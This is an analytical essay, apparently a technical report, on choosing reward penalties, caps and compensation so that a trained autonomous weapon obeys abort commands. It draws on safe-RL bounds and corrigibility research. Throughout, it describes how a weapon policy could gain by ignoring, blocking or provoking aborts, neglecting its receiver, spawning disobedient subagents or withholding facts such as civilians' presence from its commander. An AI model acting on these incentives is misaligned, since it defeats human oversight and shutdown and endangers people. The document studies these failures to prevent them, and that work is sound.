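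pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U converts income into utility. If utility simply equals income, this reduces to Y − pf, which has the same form as sM − qP. Becker accepts that a fine can be considered the price of an offence. He cites a cartoon in which a police car carries a sign with the speed limit and a charge of $5 for every mile over it, and invites drivers to pick a speed they can afford.

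Becker writes that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could reduce offences almost at will by bringing the probability of conviction close to 1 and setting the punishment above the offender's gain. He looks for a different balance because catching and punishing people is expensive, and because some offences may benefit the offender more than they harm everyone else. Neither reason applies much to an abort. A designer can multiply P by ten at no expense, and a commander who recalls a weapon does not want it to work out which recalls are worth obeying.

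The best-known experiment on fines as prices took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded for 20 weeks how often parents collected their children late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. Averaged across the centres in each group, the weekly number of late arrivals per centre was:

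| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Poor detection cannot explain this, since parents knew the staff would notice.

The break-even formula does not predict this result either. Raising P from zero lowers the score for ignoring an abort and leaves the score for obeying unchanged, so it can never switch an optimal policy from obeying to ignoring. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed how parents saw the situation. Parents may have learned that a small charge was the worst that could happen, or they may have begun to see the teacher's extra time as a service for sale rather than a favour. In the formal model for the first explanation, being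 late is worth more to parents than the fine costs them, which corresponds to a mission above the break-even value. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough charge would reduce lateness.

It is uncertain whether the increase would happen again elsewhere. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, presented versions of the day-care situation in online surveys, and respondents expected less lateness with the fine. These initial results weaken the Haifa finding but do not overturn it, because they concern what people expected to do, whereas the Haifa study counted what parents did.

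Either way, the parents are a poor model of a trained policy. The kind of policy described here has no sense of obligation for a fine to displace, and it does not infer from the size of P what else its designer might do. Parents also paid each time they were late, whereas a frozen policy receives no penalty in flight. If the designer retrains it without the penalty and A is 0, ignoring the abort earns more reward than obeying it on every mission with a positive value.

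The weapon's designer can limit M as well as raise P, whereas the day-care managers could set the fine but not what an extra half-hour was worth to a parent.

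## Checking whether a finite penalty can be large enough

In the two-option example, a designer who can put an upper limit on M can choose a finite penalty large enough to make obeying the better choice on every mission. A real flight involves thousands of decisions, but several research groups have proved similar results for long tasks. When the rewards are bounded and the designer knows the dynamics (how each action changes the state of the world), a large enough finite penalty often makes every optimal policy avoid failure. Anyone who relies on such a theorem has to show that the weapon meets the theorem's conditions.

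### A bound that allows for delay

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculated how large a penalty must be when failure comes some time after the decision that caused it. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is driving towards one too fast to stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable.

A recalled weapon can become unable to comply before it violates the recall order. Suppose it has 10 seconds to reach its safe state and needs 6. If it flies on for more than 4 seconds, it can no longer reach that state in time, but the violation occurs only when the 10 seconds run out.

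The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, which means that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps at most. After failing, the system stays in its failed state and loses C points at every step from then on. The best that an unsafe action can achieve is therefore r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever:

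[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the system able to avoid failure for good. Even if it then earns the lowest reward at every step, its return is r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to score higher if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.65 if H is 50 and about 151 if H is 500. (Thomas and colleagues start counting at the irrecoverable state, one step after the unsafe action, so a careful designer adds 1 to their H.)

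The first figure looks small only because the system loses C at every step. Losing 0.65 per step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 65, and losing 151 per step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 15,100. A system that never fails can earn at most 100.

H is the number of decisions, not seconds, between the last chance to comply and the violation. In the example above, that interval is 6 seconds. At fifty decisions a second, H is 300 and C must exceed about 19. At ten decisions a second with the same γ, H is 60 and a C of 0.83 is enough.

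To use the bound for a weapon, the designer has to include the mission reward in r_max. If completing the mission gives a reward of 200 in a single step, r_max is 200 and the required C is 200 times as large, or about 131 for 50 steps and 30,200 for 500. This is larger than necessary, because the bound allows for a reward of 200 at every step until the weapon fails. The simulator must also end the flight at the violation, since the proof assumes that a failed system receives no further reward.

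### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why a large enough penalty exists and what happens when the penalty is raised further. A value function gives the highest achievable return from each state. The paper calls a value function safe if every policy that achieves it avoids failure wherever possible and gets as much return as any safe policy can. The analysis assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a limit on how long the system can put off a failure that has become unavoidable.

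From a doomed state, the system must incur the penalty within that limit, so its return falls without bound as the penalty rises. From a recoverable state, it can follow a policy that never incurs the penalty, so its return cannot fall below a fixed level. At some finite penalty, every doomed state is worth so much less than every recoverable one that an optimal policy never enters a doomed state by choice. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, their formula gives a single penalty of about 68 for a delay of 50 steps and 15,270 for 500 steps, close to the figures from Thomas and colleagues.

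Raising the penalty further doesn't affect a safe policy, which never incurs it, so the best safe policy at a penalty of 68 is still the best at a million. But very large penalties can cause problems in training. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, and *CSPO* also mentions noisier updates and overly conservative behaviour. A designer would therefore want the smallest penalty that works.

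The minimum sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute because it depends on which states are recoverable, the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any of them, and the longest time to failure. A designer can use a cautious estimate for each, but overestimating the time to failure can make the required penalty much larger. At γ = 0.99, the penalty roughly doubles with every 69 steps added to that estimate.

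The choice of rewards matters just as much. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for holding steady at the right height, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near that height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could now earn rewards on its way to an unavoidable failure.

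A mission reward that a weapon can still collect after an abort has the same effect. If the scoring program withholds this reward once a valid abort arrives in time, the weapon gains nothing by ignoring the abort, and any positive penalty is enough when A is 0. Withholding the reward amounts to deducting M, a penalty that grows with the mission value.

Massiani and colleagues also advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. The scoring program could penalise the weapon after 4 seconds, when it passes its last chance to comply, instead of after 10. This nearly eliminates the delay, but the designer has to know exactly when that last chance comes.

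### When actions have random results

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for chance in tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. It defines a policy as safe if no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. This standard is relative, so a weapon that failed to obey three aborts in ten would meet it if no policy could do better.

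Their minmax penalty has the size

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

where D is the longest expected duration of the task, in steps, under any policy that eventually finishes it. K, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. (Read literally, their definition makes K zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so the sensible reading is the smallest difference above zero.)

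A less safe policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in ordinary reward, and it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least K. To ensure that the added risk outweighs any such gain, the penalty must exceed (r_max − r_min) × D / K. With rewards from 0 to 1 and D = 200, this threshold is 200 if K is 1 and 20,000 if K is 0.01.

The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but a smaller one can also work. A task whose rewards already favour the safest policy needs no penalty at all, and in one of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' own examples, a smaller penalty also produced safe policies. Their claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards, is therefore too strong.

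It is also hard to apply, because to find D and K exactly, a designer would have to know how long every policy takes from every state and how often it ends safely. The practical algorithm in *ROSARL* estimates the range of returns instead and leaves K out, which amounts to setting it to 1. If K is 0.01, the estimate starts about a hundred times too small, although it can grow as the agent runs into unsafe states.

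Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, make the smallest risk an explicit assumption. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides, at each step, whether to act alone or ask a human. The human decides at the same time whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The human therefore depends on the agent to defer, as a commander does when only a weapon's own policy can stop it.

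Agent and human share one score. They lose λ for each unsafe action, c_ask whenever the agent asks and c_over whenever the human oversees. Theorem 5 assumes a margin η, such that any pair of policies that is not perfectly safe has at least a probability η of a violation. Every unsafe pair then scores worse than the best safe pair if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

The reasoning resembles that behind the minmax penalty. An unsafe pair can save at most c_ask + c_over at each step, and it loses λ with probability at least η.

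The gridworld experiment used 0.1 for both costs and 50 for λ. With γ = 0.99, the value used to train the original agent, the bound is 20/η. The theorem therefore justifies a λ of 50 only if every unsafe pair has more than a 40 per cent chance of a violation. The trained agents still reached zero violations. If η were 0.0001, λ would need to be 200,000.

A weapon would need a larger penalty than this, because the shared score contains no mission reward. Adding a mission reward of 0 to 1 per step raises the bound from 20/η to 120/η. Discounting could raise it further. If η is the undiscounted probability of ever committing a violation, λ may have to be about 150 times larger to deter a violation 500 steps into the flight.

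### How a large weight reproduces a strict priority

These bounds for random outcomes all divide by a smallest difference in risk. A case with a finite number of policies shows why.

A deterministic policy chooses one action in each state. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are 2²⁰ such policies, or about a million. In a finite Markov decision process with a single score, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so a designer can ignore policies that choose at random.

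Take the earlier mission worth 100, with an abort on one mission in five. The specification counts every abort the commander sends. A shortcut through a valley raises the average mission reward by 5, but the hills may block an abort. Four of the possible policies are:

| Policy | Average mission reward | Chance of missing an abort | Score if P = 100 | Score if P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge route, obeys aborts | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
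| Coastal route, obeys aborts | 56 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Valley route, obeys aborts it receives | 69 | 0.01 | 68 | 59 |
| Ridge route, ignores aborts | 80 | 0.20 | 60 | −120 |

Under lexicographic priority, the designer keeps only the policies with the lowest chance of missing an abort, then picks the one with the highest mission reward, which here is the obedient ridge policy. With a penalty of 100, the designer would pick the valley policy instead, but a penalty of 1,000 again leads to the ridge policy.

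In general, let B be the most mission reward that any policy can gain over the best fully compliant one, and let Δ be the smallest chance of a violation among the policies that have any. Every non-compliant policy then loses if

P > B / Δ

Here B is 16 and Δ is 0.01, so any penalty above 1,600 is certain to work. The true threshold is lower because the policy that gains 16 also carries a much larger risk. With finitely many policies and at least one that never commits a violation, Δ is above zero, so a large enough finite penalty always exists. Putting aborts first in this case therefore doesn't require an infinite penalty or a separate ranking.

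### Mission values that change after training

Most of these bounds grow with the range of rewards, so the range in flight must not exceed the limit used to set the penalty. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recalculates the penalty C during training from the lowest and highest rewards recorded so far. That calculation no longer applies if planners later enter a higher target value than any used in training.

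If the policy takes the target's value as an input, software can cap that input at the highest value used in training. The cap has to cover everything the weapon could gain by flying on, including the combined value of several targets. The cap is harder to enforce if the policy estimates a target's value from camera images.

Overman and Bayati's gridworld experiment does not show that a penalty can cope with such changes. They added lava after the original agent had finished training, but they trained the layer that decides when to ask with the lava present. The experiment therefore does not test how that layer responds to something new.

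### Aborts that come too late and the theorems

The theorems for deterministic dynamics guarantee safety only from states where safety is still possible. An abort that arrives too late for the weapon to turn away changes a safe state into one where safety is no longer possible, without any action by the weapon.

Suppose the specification counts it as a violation when an abort arrives too late for the weapon to obey. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to unpredictable disturbances if one considers only the states from which the system can avoid failure whatever happens. The last seconds of an attack are never among those states, because an abort might arrive when the weapon can no longer stop. If aborts sometimes arrive then, training with a large enough penalty would produce a weapon that never attacks.

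Exempting late aborts, as the earlier definition does, avoids this result. The theorems can then apply from the moment a timely abort arrives. The designer still has to separately limit how long the weapon spends beyond recall, and any penalty for exceeding that limit needs its own bound.

### Dynamics that nobody knows exactly

As *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out, when an agent learns without a model of its surroundings, both the dynamics and the boundary of long-term safety are unknown in advance. An error about that boundary can make the penalty far too small. For example, if a designer takes H to be 50 when it is 500, a C chosen from the bound is more than 200 times too small.

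Thomas and colleagues partly address this with a model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if the set always includes the true next state. The agent gives each action a pessimistic value, based on the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe.

This gives an assessor a condition to check at each state, but the condition may fail far from the training data, where it matters most. There, the set must be large to be sure of including the truth, so every action may look bad. A damaged weapon in strong wind could easily be in such a state. The version that Thomas and colleagues tested also averages over several models instead of assuming the worst case, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

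Their extension to random dynamics, only outlined in an appendix, does not work as written. It treats an action as bad if the chance of eventual failure is at least some threshold. The formula for C requires the chance of failure within H steps to exceed that threshold even after discounting, but they also note that this chance can never exceed the threshold. The underlying difficulty is that an action just above the threshold carries almost the same risk as one just below it, so their expected penalties are nearly equal and a small reward can reverse the choice.

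### Small risks need very large penalties

The valley route shows how quickly the required penalty grows. The shortcut is worth 5 and carries a 1 per cent risk of missing an abort, so taking it changes the score by

5 − 0.01 × P

The optimal policy takes the shortcut unless P exceeds 500. If the risk is only 0.01 per cent, P must exceed 50,000 to prevent this. A penalty of 200 is more than enough to stop a weapon from openly ignoring an abort on a mission worth 100, but it has almost no effect on either of these choices.

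A penalty this rare is also hard to learn from. At a risk of 0.01 per cent, the agent would need about 30,000 simulated flights through the valley to have a 95 per cent chance of missing at least one abort.

No finite penalty may be enough if the weapon can vary its risk continuously, for example by choosing how deep into the valley to fly. Suppose that accepting a risk v gains 50√v points. A risk of 1 per cent then gains 5, as before, and a risk of 0.01 per cent gains 0.5. The score 50√v − Pv is highest when

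v = (25 / P)²

which is above zero for every finite P. At P = 500 the best policy accepts a risk of 0.25 per cent, and at P = 50,000 about one in four million. There is no smallest risk Δ to divide by, so the argument from a finite number of policies fails. Software on a digital computer does have finitely many policies, but the smallest difference between them may be too tiny for the resulting penalty to be of any use.

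A large penalty still limits the risk. If a fully compliant policy exists and the scoring program always applies the penalty without delay, an optimal policy commits a violation with probability at most B / P. At any higher probability, the expected penalty would exceed anything the policy could gain. A designer who can accept one violation in 10,000 therefore needs a P of at least 10,000 × B, however finely the weapon can adjust its risk.

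A fixed penalty cannot reliably make the weapon take exactly as much risk as its specification allows. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent may choose a rewarding but unsafe action at most one time in ten. The optimal policy always chooses that action if the penalty is below 10 and never chooses it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, including those that break the limit. Whether a weapon should refuse every risk, however small, depends on the requirement, not on the size of P.

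### Allowing for a policy that is nearly optimal

A trained policy is at best nearly optimal, so the penalty needs a further margin. On a mission worth 100 with P = 100, obeying the abort scores only 20 points more than ignoring it. A policy that ignores 5 per cent of aborts loses only 1 point on average, so a developer who knows that the policy is within 1 point of the best score cannot rule out that much disobedience. If P is 200, the difference is 120 points, and a policy within 1 point of the best score can ignore at most 0.8 per cent of aborts.

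Some algorithms add a bonus for randomness, which has a similar effect. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the work on safe value functions to this case, where a large finite penalty gives only "δ-safety", a weaker property that leaves some risk. In the one-decision example with a bonus weight of 5, the best policy ignores about 1.8 per cent of aborts when P is 100 and 0.03 per cent when P is 120. This share keeps falling as P rises but never reaches zero.

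Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty ensures safety when a neural network represents the policy. A network uses the same weights for many states, so a change that lowers the value of a doomed state may also change the value of a recoverable one.

### The bounds a designer must establish

If some policy never commits a violation, the separate conditions combine into one:

P > B / (q × Δ × γᴴ)

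H is the maximum number of steps between the choice and the penalty, and Δ can be either the smallest possible risk or the largest risk the specification tolerates. With B = 200, q = 0.9, Δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and H = 50, the penalty must exceed about 36,700. The simple comparison between obeying and ignoring the abort gave 160 for a mission of the same value.

No penalty can help if full compliance is impossible. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under a limit on worst-case cost, suggests checking this for its own method by finding at least one policy that satisfies the constraint and has a finite expected return. A weapon designer can look for such a policy before choosing P.

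A claim that a finite penalty is sufficient needs evidence for each of these bounds:

| Bound | What the designer must show |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on the gain, B | No policy can earn more than B by complying less, counting all targets, and mission values set after training cannot raise it |
| Floor on detection, q | The scoring program catches at least this share of every form of disobedience in the specification |
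| Ceiling on delay, H | The penalty arrives within H decisions in all the conditions the weapon may meet, for the γ used in training |
| Possibility of compliance | From every state in which a timely abort can arrive, some policy reaches the safe state within the time limit |
| Limit on time beyond recall | The weapon cannot gain by making aborts arrive too late, or by preventing them |
| Smallest risk, Δ | No policy carries a risk between zero and Δ, or the specification tolerates risks below Δ |
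| Error in the dynamics | The true next state always lies within the range the model predicts, including after damage |
| Distance from the optimum | The trained policy's score is close enough to the best possible to limit how often it disobeys |

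## Making the penalty infinite or tying it to the mission's value

A finite penalty works only if there is a limit on what the weapon can gain by disobeying, and that limit is hard to maintain when planners can add more valuable targets after training. A designer might instead make the penalty infinite, make it grow with the mission's value, or remove the gain from disobedience. These proposals fail in different ways. For each one, a designer needs to ask whether it ranks all the weapon's possible actions and what information it requires.

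### An infinite penalty

If the penalty P for ignoring an abort is infinite, it outweighs any finite mission reward. This works as long as some action carries no risk of a violation, because that action has a finite expected return and every risky one has an expected return of minus infinity.

A weapon in flight may have no such action. Suppose the specification counts every abort the commander sends, and an enemy could jam the link anywhere. One route has an average mission reward of 60 and a 1 per cent risk of a missed abort. The other has an average reward of 80 and a 50 per cent risk.

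safer route: 60 − 0.01 × ∞ = −∞

riskier route: 80 − 0.5 × ∞ = −∞

The routes tie, so the policy has no reason to take the safer one. Software that picks the highest value would have to break the tie arbitrarily, for instance by taking the first route in a list. A finite penalty of 1,000 gives scores of 50 and −420, and any penalty above about 41 puts the safer route first. If the designer also lets the policy refuse to launch, refusing may be the only action with no risk, and an infinite penalty then makes it the best choice on every mission.

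Q-learning has the same problem after a single violation. Each update moves a table entry part of the way towards a new estimate, so one infinite penalty sets the entry to minus infinity, and no later reward can raise it. Two actions that have each caused a violation then have the same value permanently, even if one causes a violation once in 10,000 flights and the other on every second flight.

The same arithmetic arises in Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God because the reward, if God exists, is infinite. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, points out that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected value, since half of infinity is still infinity. Going for a beer has infinite expected value too, if there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. Pascal's premises therefore favour no action over any other.

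The weapon's case is the reverse, since every risk of an infinite loss is equally bad. Hájek also discusses the view that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. A designer who applied that view to jamming and hardware faults would never find a risk-free action. A simulator can contain risk-free actions, but perhaps only because its programmers left out some faults.

The same difficulty arises in automated planning. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies tasks with "dead ends", states from which the goal cannot be reached. Its example is climbing Everest when the climbers assign an infinite penalty to their own deaths. Every route carries some risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected penalty, and the climbers cannot use that penalty to choose between plans.

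When the planner can avoid dead ends completely, an infinite cost identifies the right plan. But the standard algorithm, which updates the value of every state until the values settle, never finishes because the costs of the dead ends keep growing. Kolobov and colleagues show that methods that search outward from a known starting state can still find the plan.

### Ways to restore the ranking

The simplest reply is to add a rule for breaking ties. Hájek discusses George Schlesinger's proposal that, among actions with infinite expected value, one should choose the action most likely to win the prize. A weapon following the equivalent rule would choose the action with the lowest risk of a violation, which here is the safer route. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight but notes that it adds a principle to Pascal's argument.

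Another reply is to use an infinity that can be divided. In John Conway's surreal numbers, ω is larger than every ordinary number, but half of ω is smaller than ω. With a penalty of ω, the safer route scores 60 − 0.01ω and the riskier one 80 − 0.5ω, so the safer route scores higher. If two routes carry the same risk, their ω terms are equal, and the one with the larger mission reward scores higher.

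Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, conclude that the fault lies in adding a single undifferentiated infinity to the ordinary numbers, not in infinite value itself. They also regard the continuity axiom as a mathematical convenience rather than a requirement of rationality. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, instead uses relative utilities. A designer can get the same ranking from two ordinary numbers, one for risk and one for mission reward, as long as risk always comes first.

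Hájek also considers a finite reward that continues forever, and compares actions by their long-run average. A designer could copy this by deducting 1 point per step forever after a violation. The total loss is infinite, but the expected long-run averages are −0.01 for the safer route and −0.5 for the riskier one. However, the mission reward comes only once, so it adds nothing to an average over infinite time, and two equally risky routes tie even if one is far better for the mission. The designer would also have to give up discounting, because discounting would make the total loss finite.

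Finally, the designer can return to a finite penalty. In the earlier comparison of four policies, a large enough penalty reproduced lexicographic priority, and Kolobov and colleagues prove that one does so in their finite problems even when every plan carries some risk. In one example, a safe action costs 3, while a risky one costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, and any higher penalty makes the safe action better.

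The researchers know of no principled way to choose the penalty in general. Their guess of 500 gave the right policy on all 21 of their test problems, and a computer solved the finite-penalty version at least ten times as fast as the infinite one. The guess worked because they could inspect each problem, but doing so is much harder for a weapon whose missions may change.

### A penalty proportional to the mission value

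Instead of one penalty for every mission, the scoring program can deduct a fixed multiple of the mission value, P = κM. With A = 0, ignoring an abort then returns

sM − qκM = (s − κq)M

This is negative for every positive M if κ is greater than s/q. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.5, κ must exceed 1.6. If κ is 2, ignoring an abort loses 20 points on a mission worth 100 and 200,000 points on a mission worth a million. Each penalty is finite, but the penalties have no upper limit. The earlier result that some mission can outweigh any finite penalty does not apply, because it assumes that P stays fixed as M rises.

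A proportional penalty makes obeying an abort rank above ignoring it on every mission, and the designer does not need to know the largest mission value or s. Because s is at most 1, any κ above 1/q is enough. The other bounds on finite penalties still apply. If the penalty comes 50 steps after the mission reward, with γ = 0.99, the minimum κ rises from 1.6 to about 2.6, and at 500 steps to about 240. Small risks still need large penalties. For the valley shortcut, which added 5 per cent of M at a 1 per cent risk, κ must exceed 5 even when detection is certain.

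The scoring program must calculate the penalty from the same M that the policy stands to gain. Take the earlier weapon that can attack three targets worth 50 each, and suppose the mission order lists only one. With κ = 2, the program deducts 100, and flying on scores

0.8 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 70

so the policy ignores the abort. The safest approach is to calculate the penalty from everything the simulator would pay if the weapon carried on successfully.

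A fixed deduction for failing the mission can also make ignoring the abort score higher than obeying it on the least valuable missions. With the earlier deduction of 40 points, κ = 2 and q = 0.5, ignoring the abort scores −0.2M − 8 and obeying scores −40, so ignoring is better whenever M is below 160. Adding a fixed amount above 64 to the proportional penalty makes obeying score higher on these missions too.

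As q approaches zero, the required multiple grows without limit. With s = 0.8, κ must exceed 8 if the scoring program catches one violation in ten, and 800 if it catches one in a thousand. If it never catches a certain kind of violation, no multiple is enough. Hájek's finite version of the Wager has a similar condition. He shows that a large enough finite reward would persuade everyone who gives God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability, but the size of the reward depends on the lowest of those probabilities. There is a lowest one because he considers only finitely many people.

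When κ is too small, the policy disobeys on every mission, not only on the most valuable ones. Suppose κ = 2 and the scoring program detects only 30 per cent of one kind of violation. The expected return from such a violation is then (0.8 − 0.6)M, which is positive whatever the mission is worth. A test on low-value missions could reveal this, provided that the testers do not use the same faulty scoring program.

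A penalty proportional to the mission's value, M, also leaves the weapon with an incentive to prevent aborts. If one mission in five is aborted, blocking every abort gains it 0.16M, so the penalty for interfering with aborts has to be proportional to M as well.

Even proportional penalties can fail to rank actions if the weapon has to choose before it knows the mission's value, M. Suppose half of all missions are worth 2 points, a quarter are worth 4, an eighth are worth 8, and so on without end. Each kind of mission adds 1 to the average value, so the average is infinite. The average penalty is then infinite for a route with a 1 per cent risk of ignoring an abort and for one with a 50 per cent risk. The average mission reward is also infinite, so subtracting the average penalty from it gives an undefined result for either route.

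These values follow the St. Petersburg gamble, a game with an infinite average payout. Russell and Isaacs argue that the gamble has no fair price, and that someone who values money this way can end up paying $50 for a trip that leaves her worse off than staying home. Any real list of missions is finite, so a designer can avoid the problem by keeping such distributions out of the training model.

### Capping the mission reward

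A designer can also cap M. If the scoring program never awards more than 200 for a whole flight, the penalty of just over 320 calculated earlier for a mission worth 200 is enough for every mission when q is 0.5. With the cap, the designer does not need to predict future mission values.

A hard cap ranks obeying above ignoring but makes all missions above the cap tie with each other. The policy would have no reason to prefer a target worth 2,000 to one worth 300. A smooth cap avoids the ties. For example, the program could pay

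200 × M / (M + 100)

A mission worth 100 then earns a reward of 100, one worth 900 earns 180, and one worth 1,900 earns 190. The reward keeps rising but never reaches 200. However, the policy becomes more risk-averse. It would choose a mission worth 900 that is certain to succeed over one worth 10,000 with an even chance of success, although the second is worth 5,000 on average.

Russell and Isaacs call the usual arguments for bounded utility "generally underwhelming", partly because people could reasonably care about things without limit. Their objection concerns what rational preferences must be like. A weapon designer doesn't have to settle that question, because the designer chooses the reward and can cap it, even if that makes it a less faithful measure of the mission.

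### Paying the weapon to obey

A cap leaves some gain from disobedience, which the penalty still has to outweigh. Utility indifference removes the gain by giving an agent that accepts shutdown the reward it expected from continuing. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea with a person who holds a detonator and is ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. The system could defeat this arrangement by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it were indifferent to being destroyed.

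Exact compensation pays the weapon A = sM for obeying the abort. Ignoring it returns sM − qP, so obeying is better for every M whenever P and q are above zero. On a mission worth 200 with s = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the payment for obeying is 160. Even with a penalty of only 1, ignoring the abort returns 159.5.

Such a small penalty would be unwise in practice, because a trained policy whose score is within 1 point of the best possible could ignore every abort. The program must also reward obedience only when it is confirmed. If the program misses half of all ignored aborts and rewards the weapon as if it had obeyed, ignoring an abort earns an average of 160 from the mission and 80 from mistaken rewards. The penalty must then exceed 160.

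Compensation also changes what the weapon gains by influencing whether an abort arrives. For the same mission, with an abort on one flight in five, the average returns for a policy that obeys every abort are:

| Payment for obeying | Aborts left alone | Every abort blocked | An abort provoked on every flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 160 | 0 |
| 140 | 156 | 160 | 140 |
| 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
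| 180 | 164 | 160 | 180 |

If the weapon gets too little reward for being aborted, or none, it gains by blocking aborts. If the reward is 180, it gains by provoking them, for example by flying towards civilians so that the commander recalls it. Only a reward of exactly 160 removes both incentives, although a small error may not matter if the weapon would lose more than it gains by blocking or provoking an abort.

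Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol car production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car and earns a set amount for each electric one. It can also give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven values for the electric cars. The agent lobbied to delay the press when the value was below 2 points, lobbied to bring it forward when the value was above 2, and did not lobby when it was exactly 2. The agent planned with perfect knowledge of its small world, so the experiment shows which behaviour the reward makes optimal, but not whether a trained policy would learn it.

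The designer therefore has to know what the weapon would have earned. If the scoring program uses 0.7 for s when the true value is 0.8, it awards 140 points instead of 160 for the mission worth 200. The penalty must make up the missing 20 points, so P must exceed 40 when q is 0.5. On a mission worth 10,000, the same error leaves a shortfall of 1,000 points, and P must exceed 2,000. Because the shortfall grows in proportion to the mission's value, the designer again needs a proportional penalty or a cap.

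Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the compensating reward itself when someone presses the button, so nobody has to work it out in advance. In training, a simulator could estimate this reward by copying the flight when the abort arrives and running several copies on without the abort.

### What compensation leaves unprotected

The payment also depends on the moment from which the program measures the lost reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that pays the agent the reward it expects when it reaches the state in which a human can press the button. The agent may still gain by avoiding that state, so the paper suggests paying what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

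Suppose a weapon can fly directly to its target or pass a checkpoint where the commander may recall it. The mission is worth 200, and the detour lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6. At the checkpoint, the expected reward for continuing is 120, so a reward of 120 for being recalled makes the weapon indifferent to a recall there. But flying directly has an expected reward of 160, so the weapon has an incentive to skip the checkpoint. If the recall reward is raised to 160, a weapon at the checkpoint gains 40 by provoking a recall. No single recall reward removes both incentives, so the designer needs a separate rule against skipping the checkpoint.

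Indifference also means that the weapon has no reason to prepare for an abort. A LessWrong reference page, also called *utility indifference*, gives the compensation as

θ = best expected return from continuing − best expected return from obeying

Suppose obeying is worth 0 if the weapon has enough fuel to fly home, and −50 if it must ditch in the sea. When fuel runs low, the reward added for obeying rises from 160 to 210, so the total for obeying stays at 160. The policy would therefore use up its reserve fuel for the slightest gain on the mission. According to the page, an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein has cast doubt on this version, and the minus sign in front of the second term is a reason for suspicion.

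A weapon trained this way would not protect its radio receiver either, because it expects the same return whether or not an abort can reach it. Carey and Everitt list this neglect among the method's known failures, and add that such agents may not make sure they receive correct instructions and may create subagents that disobey. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already studied such agents in *Corrigibility*. According to Holtman, they proved that none of the designs they considered ensured that subagents would obey shutdown commands, and concluded that the problem was still wide open. Holtman claims to have solved it by adding a layer to the agent's reward, and proves that the layer works in a large set of model worlds, excluding those with forces hostile enough to break it.

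An alternative called causal indifference scores the agent as if it had no influence over its instructions. In training, a simulator could choose abort times at random before each flight and deliver the aborts directly to the policy, regardless of what the weapon had done to its radio or operator. The weapon would gain nothing by blocking or provoking aborts, but it would still need to keep enough fuel to obey them. Carey and Everitt note that this method does not give the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed. For example, a weapon could obey every abort but fail to report civilians whose presence would have led its commander to order one.

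## Ranking abort compliance strictly above the mission

Penalties, caps and compensation all combine the abort and the mission into one score, so the designer has to keep checking that the mission cannot outweigh the abort. Lexicographic priority keeps two separate scores and uses the mission score only to break ties on abort compliance. It is named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

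### Comparing policies on two numbers

Let v be the probability that a policy violates the abort requirement, and m its average mission reward. Policy 1 ranks above policy 2 if

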